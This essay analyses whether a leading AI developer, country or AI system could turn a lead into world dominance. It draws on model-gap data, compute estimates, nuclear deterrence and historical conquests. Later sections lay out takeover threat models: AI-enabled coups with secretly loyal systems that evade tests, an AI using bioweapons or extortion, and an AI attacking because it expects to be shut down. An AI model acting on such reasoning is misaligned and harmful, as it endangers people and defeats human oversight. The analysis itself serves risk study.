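Customers supply data as well as revenue. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models, which customers can use only through the company's own service, may be able to train them directly on user feedback. A developer of open-weight models often doesn't see how people use them, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model on their own machine.

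Kokotajlo also thought that leading companies could slow their competitors by lobbying for rules that make it harder to enter the market. Some rules could slow competitors a great deal. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have removed some of the closed companies' nearest competitors from the American market.

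In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that a lead might become easier to keep once it was large enough, because a developer with outdated technology may be unable to use the leader's latest ideas. He added that an AI system's parts, unlike human employees, need not have interests of their own, so no disgruntled employee would take its secrets to a competitor. This advantage is still limited in 2026, because people do the most important parts of model training and can change jobs.

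### How followers catch up

When Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest results. He expected such openness to make the race closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can build systems close to the best.

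Openness also helps small groups. If nobody shares, each project has to make every discovery itself, and Bostrom expected a group twice as large to have more than twice the chance of winning. If everyone shares and the winner only has to add one last insight, a group's chance is roughly proportional to its size. A small group could then win if it had enough hardware to use the insight at once. Having that much hardware looks less likely in 2026, when computing power is scarce even at the largest companies.

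Secrecy makes hiring harder. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and the most talented young ones have the most to gain from it, so a company that forbids publication may lose them to one that allows it. Even so, the leading companies have become more secretive, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report illustrate. But researchers who change jobs still take with them a good idea of which experiments worked.

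Followers can also copy a model without knowing how its developer built it. They send it many questions, collect the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones, a method called distillation. They can do this through the same paid service as any other customer. *Against racing to AGI* notes that some developers have accused competitors of doing so. It also gives a more general reason why following is easier than leading. If extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains, the leader needs more of them for each advance, while a follower can still make large gains with less.

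But copying takes time, even when the idea is public. Bostrom pointed out that companies do original research partly to gain the skill to understand and use other people's results. A reader of Katja Grace's summary of *Superintelligence* asked why a group with access to a rival's code couldn't run it. Another reader replied that the group might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might depend on hardware the group didn't have.

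Stealing a model's weights would be the quickest way to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level security scale. The top level would protect them from a determined attack by a well-resourced state, but they could not reach it within a few months. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing or copying.

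A rival that stole the leader's model would close the gap in models at first, but it would soon fall behind again without enough chips to run many copies and enough expertise to build a better successor. *Against racing to AGI* notes that advanced AI might supply some of that expertise.

The leader can also lose time through its own mistakes. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A rival could cause similar delays through sabotage. Even one such delay matters when the lead is only three or four months.

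### Coalitions of followers

Chinese laboratories already share much of their work by publishing it, without the coalition that Kokotajlo doubted followers could easily organise. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan gave the example of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method that reduces the computing power and memory a model needs. DeepSeek developed it, and other Chinese laboratories such as Z.ai have adopted it. Any developer can also start from the best open-weight model instead of training one from scratch.

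Followers could pool their chips too. If a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, four laboratories the size of the Chinese one would together have slightly more. The Chinese government could try to force such a merger, though it would have to get competing companies to work together and connect chips in different places.

A coalition of this kind might not last. A reader of Grace's summary argued that a country leaving a joint nuclear project has to build its own reactors and obtain fissile material, while one leaving a joint AI project may only need to steal some thumb drives. Members who expect others to leave this way will be reluctant to share their best work.

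### How long earlier leads lasted

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union in six technologies that both considered strategically important. The follower was 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb and 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The other gaps were much shorter, at four months for satellites, four for intercontinental missiles and one for human spaceflight.

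The Soviet Union took four years to match the atomic bomb even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on detailed design information, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American one. The stolen plans saved research, but Soviet engineers still needed years to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. If AI is similar, a shortage of chips will hold followers back longer than a shortage of ideas.

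In the eighteenth century, Parliament tried to protect Britain's lead in textile manufacturing by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, about twenty years after Richard Arkwright patented his in England. The bans probably slowed the spread of the technology, but they could not stop people from taking their knowledge abroad.

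A lead can also end without a leak. Bostrom described how cryptographers working for British intelligence discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academic researchers discovered them independently and published them in 1976 and 1978. Of these cases, this one is probably the most like an algorithmic discovery in AI, because nobody needed a factory to use it. Britain's lead lasted only a few years and didn't give it power over its rivals.

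Bostrom thought globalisation and surveillance might shorten such gaps in future but would not eliminate them. Even a follower who can closely monitor the leader may need months to switch to a better approach.

### Model gaps in late 2026

Many recent estimates compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a capability index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

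The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. China's best open-weight models, which rivals can build on, are therefore about three months ahead of America's.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, averages the 2026 gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Mozilla uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

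| Measure | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka: general index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI: general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla: length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry: cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*: public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*: private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The lag is about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers may be training their models on the public questions, or on very similar ones, which would raise their scores on those benchmarks more than it improves their performance on other tasks. If so, the true lag may be longer than the general indexes suggest.

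These figures measure how quickly a capability becomes available to everyone, whereas the lead premise concerns the leader's advantage over the next-best project, which may be another closed company just behind. In Mozilla's ranking for 1 September 2026, closed models held the first four places and open-weight models the next four. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader, so all four closed models were within three points of one another. Wang puts the gap between American and Chinese laboratories at six to nine months, well above Raschka's figure for the best Chinese open-weight model.

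Anthropic may be pulling ahead of other American companies. METR estimated a smaller speed-up when the analysis included other developers' models, though part of that difference may come from the benchmarks.

### Whether the gap is growing

The trend depends heavily on which models and tests one compares. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures a lag of nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and of only 2 to 3.5 months more recently. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek followed V3 within a month with R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. SemiAnalysis, which averages scores on four benchmarks, found that V3 had already almost matched GPT-4o, then about seven months old.

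The lag also grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public and 93 days behind 29 days later. Comparing lags at release avoids this problem. Raschka's figures for lag at release show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026.

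Epoch AI's estimate of the average lead has risen slightly, from three months (about 7 points on its index) to four months (8 points). In Mozilla's data, however, the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That would be surprising, since followers who depend on copying should slow down as they get closer to the leader. Overall, the public evidence suggests that the lead has stayed at a few months while progress has accelerated, which would mean that the lead in ideas has grown.

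### Gaps in computing power

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted and measured the site's cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat the buildings could release, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the site contained.

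Cottier and Bye concluded that the working chips at the Huawei site were equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Comparing single sites exaggerates some differences between the countries and hides others. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares chip production, measured as the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts the power capacity of data centres of all kinds.

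| What is compared | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Computing power produced by Nvidia and Huawei (Somala and Bye) | about 25 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 and the Huawei site (Cottier and Bye) | about 14 to 1 |
| Total AI computing power (Parrack; Freedom Frequency) | 7 or 9 to 1 |
| A leading laboratory in each country (Parrack) | about 3.5 to 1 |
| Power capacity of all data centres (Everlyn and colleagues) | about 2.3 to 1 |

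China lags much further behind in chip production than in usable computing power, partly because its companies can import chips and rent them abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's use of foreign cloud services at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Huawei site.

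The American lead depends partly on export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Without such imports, Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, according to Somala and Bye.

A follower can build a model comparable to the leader's with less total computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which used about 100,000 chips, despite having far fewer chips in total. But if training runs keep growing, a single leading model will need millions of chips by 2030. China's shortage would then limit the models it could train as well as the number of copies it could run.

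### Models that companies do not release

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models. His method dates a capability from its public release, so it leaves out the time when only the developer could use it. Suppose a leader uses a new model internally for five months before releasing it, and a follower uses its own for two months and releases it three months after the leader's. The true lead is then six months.

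The gap between public releases understates the leader's lead only when the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does. The gap is accurate if both wait equally long and too large if the follower waits longer. But the leader has more reason to wait as its models become more useful for research, because a release gives rivals something to copy. Safety problems can also delay a release. OpenAI's cancelled release kept a model it had already built off the public charts.

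### How much progress the leaders keep

The earlier formula for the lead gives a rough estimate of how much these hidden months matter. Suppose closed models were three months ahead of open-weight ones a year ago, progress has since been twice as fast as before, and the developers of open-weight models kept no discoveries secret. If the lead is still three months, the closed companies have kept about 10 percent of new progress to themselves. If it is now four months, the share is about 16 percent. With progress only 1.4 times as fast, the shares fall to about 6 and 12 percent.

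These shares are close to the 10 percent that Kokotajlo imagined when he explained why a leader's advantage in time would shrink. But if closed companies have also started holding back their best models three months longer than their followers do, today's four-month lag is really seven months. At twice the old pace, they would then keep a share of about 29 percent, close to the 30 percent that Kokotajlo thought would probably be enough for a single corporation.

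However, the 29 percent would belong to all the closed companies together. One company could have that much only if it made nearly all the secret discoveries and the others failed to find or copy them. The evidence therefore supports a lasting American lead in computing power much better than a lasting lead for any one company.

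## How large a lead must be to give dominance

The United States may keep its lead in computing power for years, but having more chips than China does not give it control over China. The conversion premise is that whoever is far enough ahead in AI could turn that lead into power over everyone else. Nobody has tried this, so estimates of the lead required come mostly from past conflicts in which one side had much better technology.

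### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo's case for dominance in a gradual takeoff rests on his belief that a thirty-year lead would have been enough to conquer the industrial world. He imagines all of 1939 Germany sent back to 1910 and estimates its military strength at about 400 points above that of the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 percent of the time. Weapons improved quickly in that era. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks that in a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, only a shortage of ammunition would limit the newer ones.

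Supply problems weaken this comparison, because Germany in 1939 depended on foreign trade, and the industry of 1910 could not have provided the fuel and steel that its tanks and aircraft needed. Kokotajlo accepted that the German economy would collapse, but he expected Germany to conquer western Europe first and use the industry there, or to reorganise its own economy within a year or two. Even then, factories built for the products of 1910 would have needed a lot of retooling to make parts for a 1939 bomber. An AI with decades of extra knowledge would have a similar problem, because it would have to start with the mines, factories and power stations of its own time.

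Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and months to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would then be as large as the coalition's.

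More than five weeks of earlier bombing and the poor training of many Iraqi troops also contributed to this result. The coalition had a narrow aim as well. It wanted Iraq out of Kuwait, and it left Saddam Hussein in power. When the United States tried to control Iraq itself after 2003, its technological lead was no smaller, but its troops fought there for more than eight years and about 4,500 of them died. Sam Winter-Levy, a security researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the same point about Vietnam and the Taliban in an interview that he and Nikita Lalwani gave to 80,000 Hours in November 2025. Better weapons can destroy an army in days without making a population obey, but a population's ability to resist control protects it only from a conqueror who needs its obedience.

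The Spanish conquests in the Americas look like a more extreme case, but it is hard to say how much of their success the Spaniards owed to steel, horses and guns. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later. Smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population before it fell, and tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities fought on his side. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men, but he arrived at the end of an Inca civil war.

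Kokotajlo replies that an AI could find allies too. This is a good reply on that point, since the Spaniards had to win their allies after landing, and an AI could offer money, inventions or military help to people who already have enemies. But the reply doesn't address disease. The Aztecs and Incas had also never heard of Europe, whereas people have discussed AI takeover for decades. The conquests show that a few outsiders can bring down an empire by exploiting its divisions, but they give no usable figure for how large a lead this takes.

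### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs until 1949, but at first it lacked the means to turn this into world rule. It had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, with few aircraft able to carry them. In 1949 the Harmon report, written by a committee of American officers, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would reduce the Soviet Union's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent without forcing it to surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

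The United States was better able to attack in the early 1950s, when it had many more bombs and the Soviet Union could hardly reach America with its own. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale describes how senior officers and other hawks called for a preventive war, an idea that never went further than a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths and said, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not expect the public to tolerate a surprise attack and did not want to be the aggressor in a new war. The United States therefore lacked the will to attack throughout this period, and for most of its monopoly it also lacked the means.

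Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, would count willingness to use power as part of a decisive strategic advantage. In his view, a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, gives no such advantage. Bostrom treats ability and willingness separately, which is more useful for thinking about AI because an AI might have the same weapons as a democratic government but none of its scruples about using them.

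### Why a first strike needs near certainty

A state that can absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker has a second-strike capability. Other states can compete with it and pressure it, but they cannot safely threaten its survival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Even so, as Winter-Levy points out, the United States has little power to make either country give way on the issues it cares about most.

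To dominate such a state by force, an attacker would have to disarm it in one blow. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple model of this decision. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the strike removes the enemy's ability to retaliate, $V$ the value of winning, $D$ the damage from retaliation and $I$ the cost of the attack. Attacking is better than waiting if

$$\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I>0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi>\frac{D+I}{D+V}$$

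If the attack itself takes few resources and retaliation would hurt the attacker as much as victory would benefit it, the attacker needs a chance of success above 50 percent for the attack to be worthwhile. If retaliation would hurt the attacker 99 times as much as victory would benefit it, that chance must be above 99 percent.

Such confidence is very hard to reach because the attacker must destroy the whole arsenal at once. A single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose the enemy has 10 submarines at sea and 100 missile trucks, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each. Its chance of destroying all 110 is about 33 percent. To raise this to 99 percent, it would need about a 99.99 percent chance against each target.

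Some strategists reject this all-or-nothing standard. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war by threatening the other side's weapons, on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. An attacker that thinks this way might accept a 95 percent effective strike if it feared something worse. But most academic deterrence theorists hold that even a few surviving weapons would make the attack irrational.

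An attacker can test a missile, but it cannot rehearse sinking every enemy submarine while destroying every missile truck and silo. Nor can it safely test malware on the enemy's real command network, since the trial could look like the start of an attack. It would have to rely on a model of the network, whose accuracy would be limited by what the attacker knew about a closely guarded system. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty would believe it, and whether he would then risk the country on it.

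### What AI could do to nuclear deterrence

AI might weaken a second-strike capability in several ways. It could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites to track submarines. It could search satellite images for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, and so shrink the area an attacker has to hit. Better software could help missile defences distinguish warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy thinks the most plausible route is a cyberattack on the networks that carry warnings and launch orders, though he finds it the hardest to assess. Even a short delay in retaliation could give an attacker more time to find the remaining weapons.

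Defenders have countermeasures to all of these, and many are cheap. They can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks or play recordings of submarines underwater. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and would probably survive a nuclear bomb directly above, so locating them doesn't help. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may instruct the captain to retaliate if the country no longer exists. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may make military deception more effective and so help deterrence survive, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

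In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that money has been the main obstacle to a disarming strike. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. The leading country could then afford thousands of radar satellites, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. He thinks this might reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against one.

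Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. In his example a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so it is cheaper to add missiles than to intercept them. He then imagines interceptors at $100,000, a hundredfold reduction, but the tenfold reduction he predicts would bring the price only to $1 million, the same as a missile. In his accounts for two rocket companies, research and administration make up about half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production, which he thinks is possible because design and testing also make up much of the price of components.

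Whether deterrence survives depends on how fast the leader can turn better AI into a threat to its rival's weapons and how fast the rival can respond. Some responses are slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Netting and decoys take much less time, but the rival has to know it needs them. It would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing data it already collected. During the Cold War, the United States was for a time surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

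A fast takeoff makes the conversion premise more plausible because it could give the leader new capabilities before anyone could respond. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces without significant losses. Winter-Levy doubts that governments would change their plans and take such a gamble within months of a breakthrough, even if the technology worked. His objection is strongest if people, rather than an AI, make the decision.

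### How slowly armies change

Germany in 1939 and the coalition in 1991 had their better weapons in service, with trained crews and stocks of ammunition, while a laboratory with a better model has none of this. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how long a general-purpose technology takes to get from the laboratory into military service. Such a technology improves for decades and is used throughout the economy. They expect AI to be one, and their main case is electricity.

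Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900. But Britain's worldwide naval network was still patchy in 1914, and the German air force lacked a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The American navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority at sea. Radar, one of the most important military uses of electricity, came in the 1940s. Submarines spread faster because they were a single kind of weapon. The first modern one entered American service in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets by 1913.

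Delay does not in itself remove the leader's advantage. If the leader and the follower both need five years to turn a discovery into working weapons, a leader that is one year ahead in the laboratory will later be one year ahead on the battlefield. In general,

$$\text{lead in working weapons}=\text{lead in time}+T_F-T_L$$

where $T_F$ and $T_L$ are the times that the follower and the leader need to put a discovery to use. Suppose the leader is 18 months ahead in AI but takes five years, and the follower takes three. The follower will then have the new weapons six months earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, this is China's plan. It would accept being one or two years behind in models and try to win by putting AI into robots, drones and missiles sooner.

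Ding and Dafoe think the country with the strongest civilian industry in the new technology has the advantage. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but it fell behind in military electrification. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. A strong industry can also shorten the delay in an emergency. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year.

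AI might shorten some of these delays further by inventing the necessary equipment and writing the training manuals. It can do less about officers who protect their authority, unless it replaces them. The historical evidence therefore suggests that governments and armies run by people convert a lead into dominance slowly, but it is little guide to what an AI with its own factories and machines could do.

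### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might gain control without fighting by growing until everyone else is economically insignificant. According to the Forethought analysis described earlier, this requires more than half of world output, growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, and tight control over technology. If AI increased American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share of world output would rise from about a quarter to about 73 percent, close to Forethought's figure of 70 percent.

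Forethought illustrates accelerating growth with an equation in which an economy of size $Y$ grows according to

$$\frac{dY}{dt}=kY^2, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is the economy's starting size and $k$ is a constant. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. The table applies this equation to a leading bloc and the rest of the world, assuming they neither trade with nor copy each other.

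| Growth of the bloc's output | Share of world output if it starts at 51% | Share if it starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 51% | 60% |
| 10 times | 59% | 86% |
| 100 times | 84% | 98% |

If the bloc starts with a bare majority, its output has to grow a hundredfold before its share reaches 84 percent. The rest of the world would have all that time to copy its technology or interfere.

No country can make everything it needs. For example, several countries carry out essential steps in making advanced chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, though a country that expects its economy to double every few weeks could accept such a loss for a while. A more serious problem is that selling AI services abroad also moves the new technology there. If American AI companies help German manufacturers build robots, those robots and the next generation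 they build will be in Germany. But technology does not always spread fast enough to close a gap. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving notes that income per person in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today.

Members of the winning bloc would also have a reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology might prevent this, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

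A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would keep its advantage even after others caught up in technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of these resources.

In the discussion of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, one reader suggested that dominance requires at most half of world output, because an AI with that much could win by military force. But half is too little against a nuclear-armed state, since even North Korea can deter far richer countries. Extreme wealth could still help by paying for missile defence. If stopping a missile costs ten times as much as building one, a bloc with 98 percent of world output could afford to stop every missile that the other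 2 percent could build, because its economy would be about fifty times as large. Its opponents might then turn to weapons that interceptors cannot stop, such as nuclear torpedoes or bombs smuggled into ports. Outgrowing the rest of the world may therefore give dominance over nuclear powers, but only after a long and very visible period of growth.

### Taking over a state from within

Kokotajlo replied to Christiano that a company that can gain control of the American government does not need to fight it. The obstacle to such a takeover has always been that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and police, who can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament.

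Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this obstacle. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader, or could have secret loyalties that their developer built in and that tests do not reveal. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts in strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. Forethought's summary of the report names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely plotters, and warns that established democracies are also at risk.

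In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025) of 80,000 Hours, Davidson describes three forms such a seizure could take. Plotters could turn the existing army against the government. A private group could build its own force of AI-controlled weapons, but would have to keep it hidden while it was small enough for the state to destroy. An elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks on his power step by step.

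For a coup, the plotters' lead over the people who could stop them at home matters more than their lead over the next AI company, provided that the government and its watchdogs are not using that company's systems. A model that a company keeps to itself for a few months might be enough of a lead. But the first two kinds of loyalty are useful only once AI systems run much of the army and the administration, so slow adoption delays this route as well. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would prevent one company's hidden loyalties from reaching all of those systems.

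A group that seized the United States would not control the world, but it would have the country's nuclear weapons, its chips and about a quarter of world output. Forethought notes that the group could also block profitable technology exports more easily than a democratic government could. The power might instead end up with an AI, because a group that relies on AI to seize power cannot easily use people to keep that AI under control, and an AI with its own aims could exploit the same loyal workforce.

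### One field where attack beats defence

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Sotala argues that an AI could win if it were good enough at some form of attack to overcome humanity's defence against it, even if it weren't better than humans at everything. If attack is much easier than defence in that field, a small advantage may be enough. Sotala's example is biological warfare combined with moderate skill in logistics and production. Defenders have to stop every attack, and a single outbreak can cost millions to contain.

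This means the AI needs a lead over the defences in one field, and its lead over the next laboratory matters little unless that laboratory's AI helps with the defence. How far intelligence can rise above the human level also matters less.

The skill an AI needs to take over depends on what it wants afterwards. An AI that relies on power stations run by people would destroy itself if it attacked without some way to rebuild or a weapon that spares what it depends on. Progress in automation makes this requirement easier to meet. An AI that cares about the people now alive would need a gentler and therefore more difficult method. Sotala adds that an AI that expects humans to destroy it might attack even if it is unsure it can rebuild.

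The argument is stronger for destruction than for dominance. Attackers have had similar advantages in many fields before, and society has mostly withstood them, as the security expert Bruce Schneier says in a passage that Sotala quotes. To rule, an AI would also have to deal with the survivors, including any with nuclear weapons.

### Which actors could convert which lead

Christiano granted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but denied that a company could. The evidence mostly supports him as long as the company remains separate from the state. Open conquest requires industry, an army and a territory to defend, all of which a country already has.

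A major power with working weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of its rivals' could probably defeat any state without nuclear weapons, though it might not be able to govern it. The American lead over China in AI models is much shorter, six to nine months by Wang's estimate. For that lead to be worth 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance about 27 to 60 times as fast as it did in the twentieth century. For a company three months ahead, it would have to advance 80 to 120 times as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old pace, but that estimate concerns software, and weapons take longer to build.

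Against a nuclear power, a lead of any length gives dominance only if the leader uses it to develop the capability for a disarming strike, or a nearly perfect defence, before the other side can respond. This looks very difficult if AI progress is gradual, even with a lead of several years. After a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of months might suffice if the rival did not notice what was happening, but the leader would still have to be willing to act on an untested plan.

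A company could do more with a small lead if a government already relied on its AI. A few months of exclusive access to the best AI might be enough to take control of a state whose army and administration depended on the company's systems. The same lead would help very little in a state that had kept people in those jobs or bought its AI from several suppliers.

An AI acting for itself could use any of these routes, but it might weigh the gains and losses differently. Under the first-strike formula, a state that expects retaliation to be 99 times as bad as victory is good will attack only if it is at least 99 percent sure of success. An AI that doesn't care about cities and expects to lose only a tenth as much as it could gain would need to be about 9 percent sure. But if its chips and power supply are near the missiles' targets, it also has a great deal to lose.

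## Catastrophe without a dominant winner

Suppose no project ever gets well ahead. Several companies and countries have AI systems of similar ability, and none could overpower the rest. The lead premise is then false, and no single AI can take over the world. But a great many people could still die, and humanity could still lose control of its future.

### Enough power for a catastrophe

An AI needs only a major strategic advantage to kill a great many people. Sotala uses this term for enough power to cause a catastrophe. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* defines a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with at least ten million deaths.

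Sotala names biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as "crucial capabilities" that could do this much damage. An AI superior in one of them would be dangerous even if, as some sceptics argue, intelligence has many dimensions and no machine will be superior in all of them.

Even human-level ability may be enough for an AI to cause a catastrophe. Sotala (2024), in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, the Polish translation of the chapter that the earlier post summarises, notes that the Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tons of smallpox virus a year. Sotala thinks such weapons haven't killed millions because of the values of the people in charge of them, and an AI in control of them might have different values. But the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. An AI would need a comparable organisation, human accomplices or much better automation.

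An AI that cannot rule the world has to expect retaliation for an attack, which should deter it if it wants to survive. Sotala describes several situations in which it might attack anyway. It might be hard to trace, have human allies who protect it, or run an organisation that nobody can attack without hurting many bystanders. It could also extort people by threatening limited harm unless they give it more resources.

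A catastrophe of this size could lead to a worse one. Governments struggling with a pandemic or a collapsed power grid are less able to plan ahead and cooperate, so the next AI that escapes control might do more damage than the first.

This route to mass death does not need the speed, lead or unity premises, since one escaped system is enough. It needs the motive premise and a weak form of the conversion premise, because the AI has to overcome the defences in only one field. The correction premise has to hold only until the attack, because even if people stopped the AI a week later, ten million might already have died.

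Krakovna (2015) had already written, in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, that she would expect general AI to be an existential risk even if she knew an intelligence explosion was impossible. She argued that companies and governments would still keep making their systems more powerful, and that slow institutions might not cope with an AI that took months or even years to pass human level.

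Alex Mennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, suggested that an AI might become good at taking over the world before it became good at programming better AI. Power would then probably shift more slowly, and several AIs might each gain a decisive advantage over humanity without gaining one over each other. Mennen also expected these AIs to surpass people by a smaller margin, which would make their takeover attempts more likely to fail and containment more useful.

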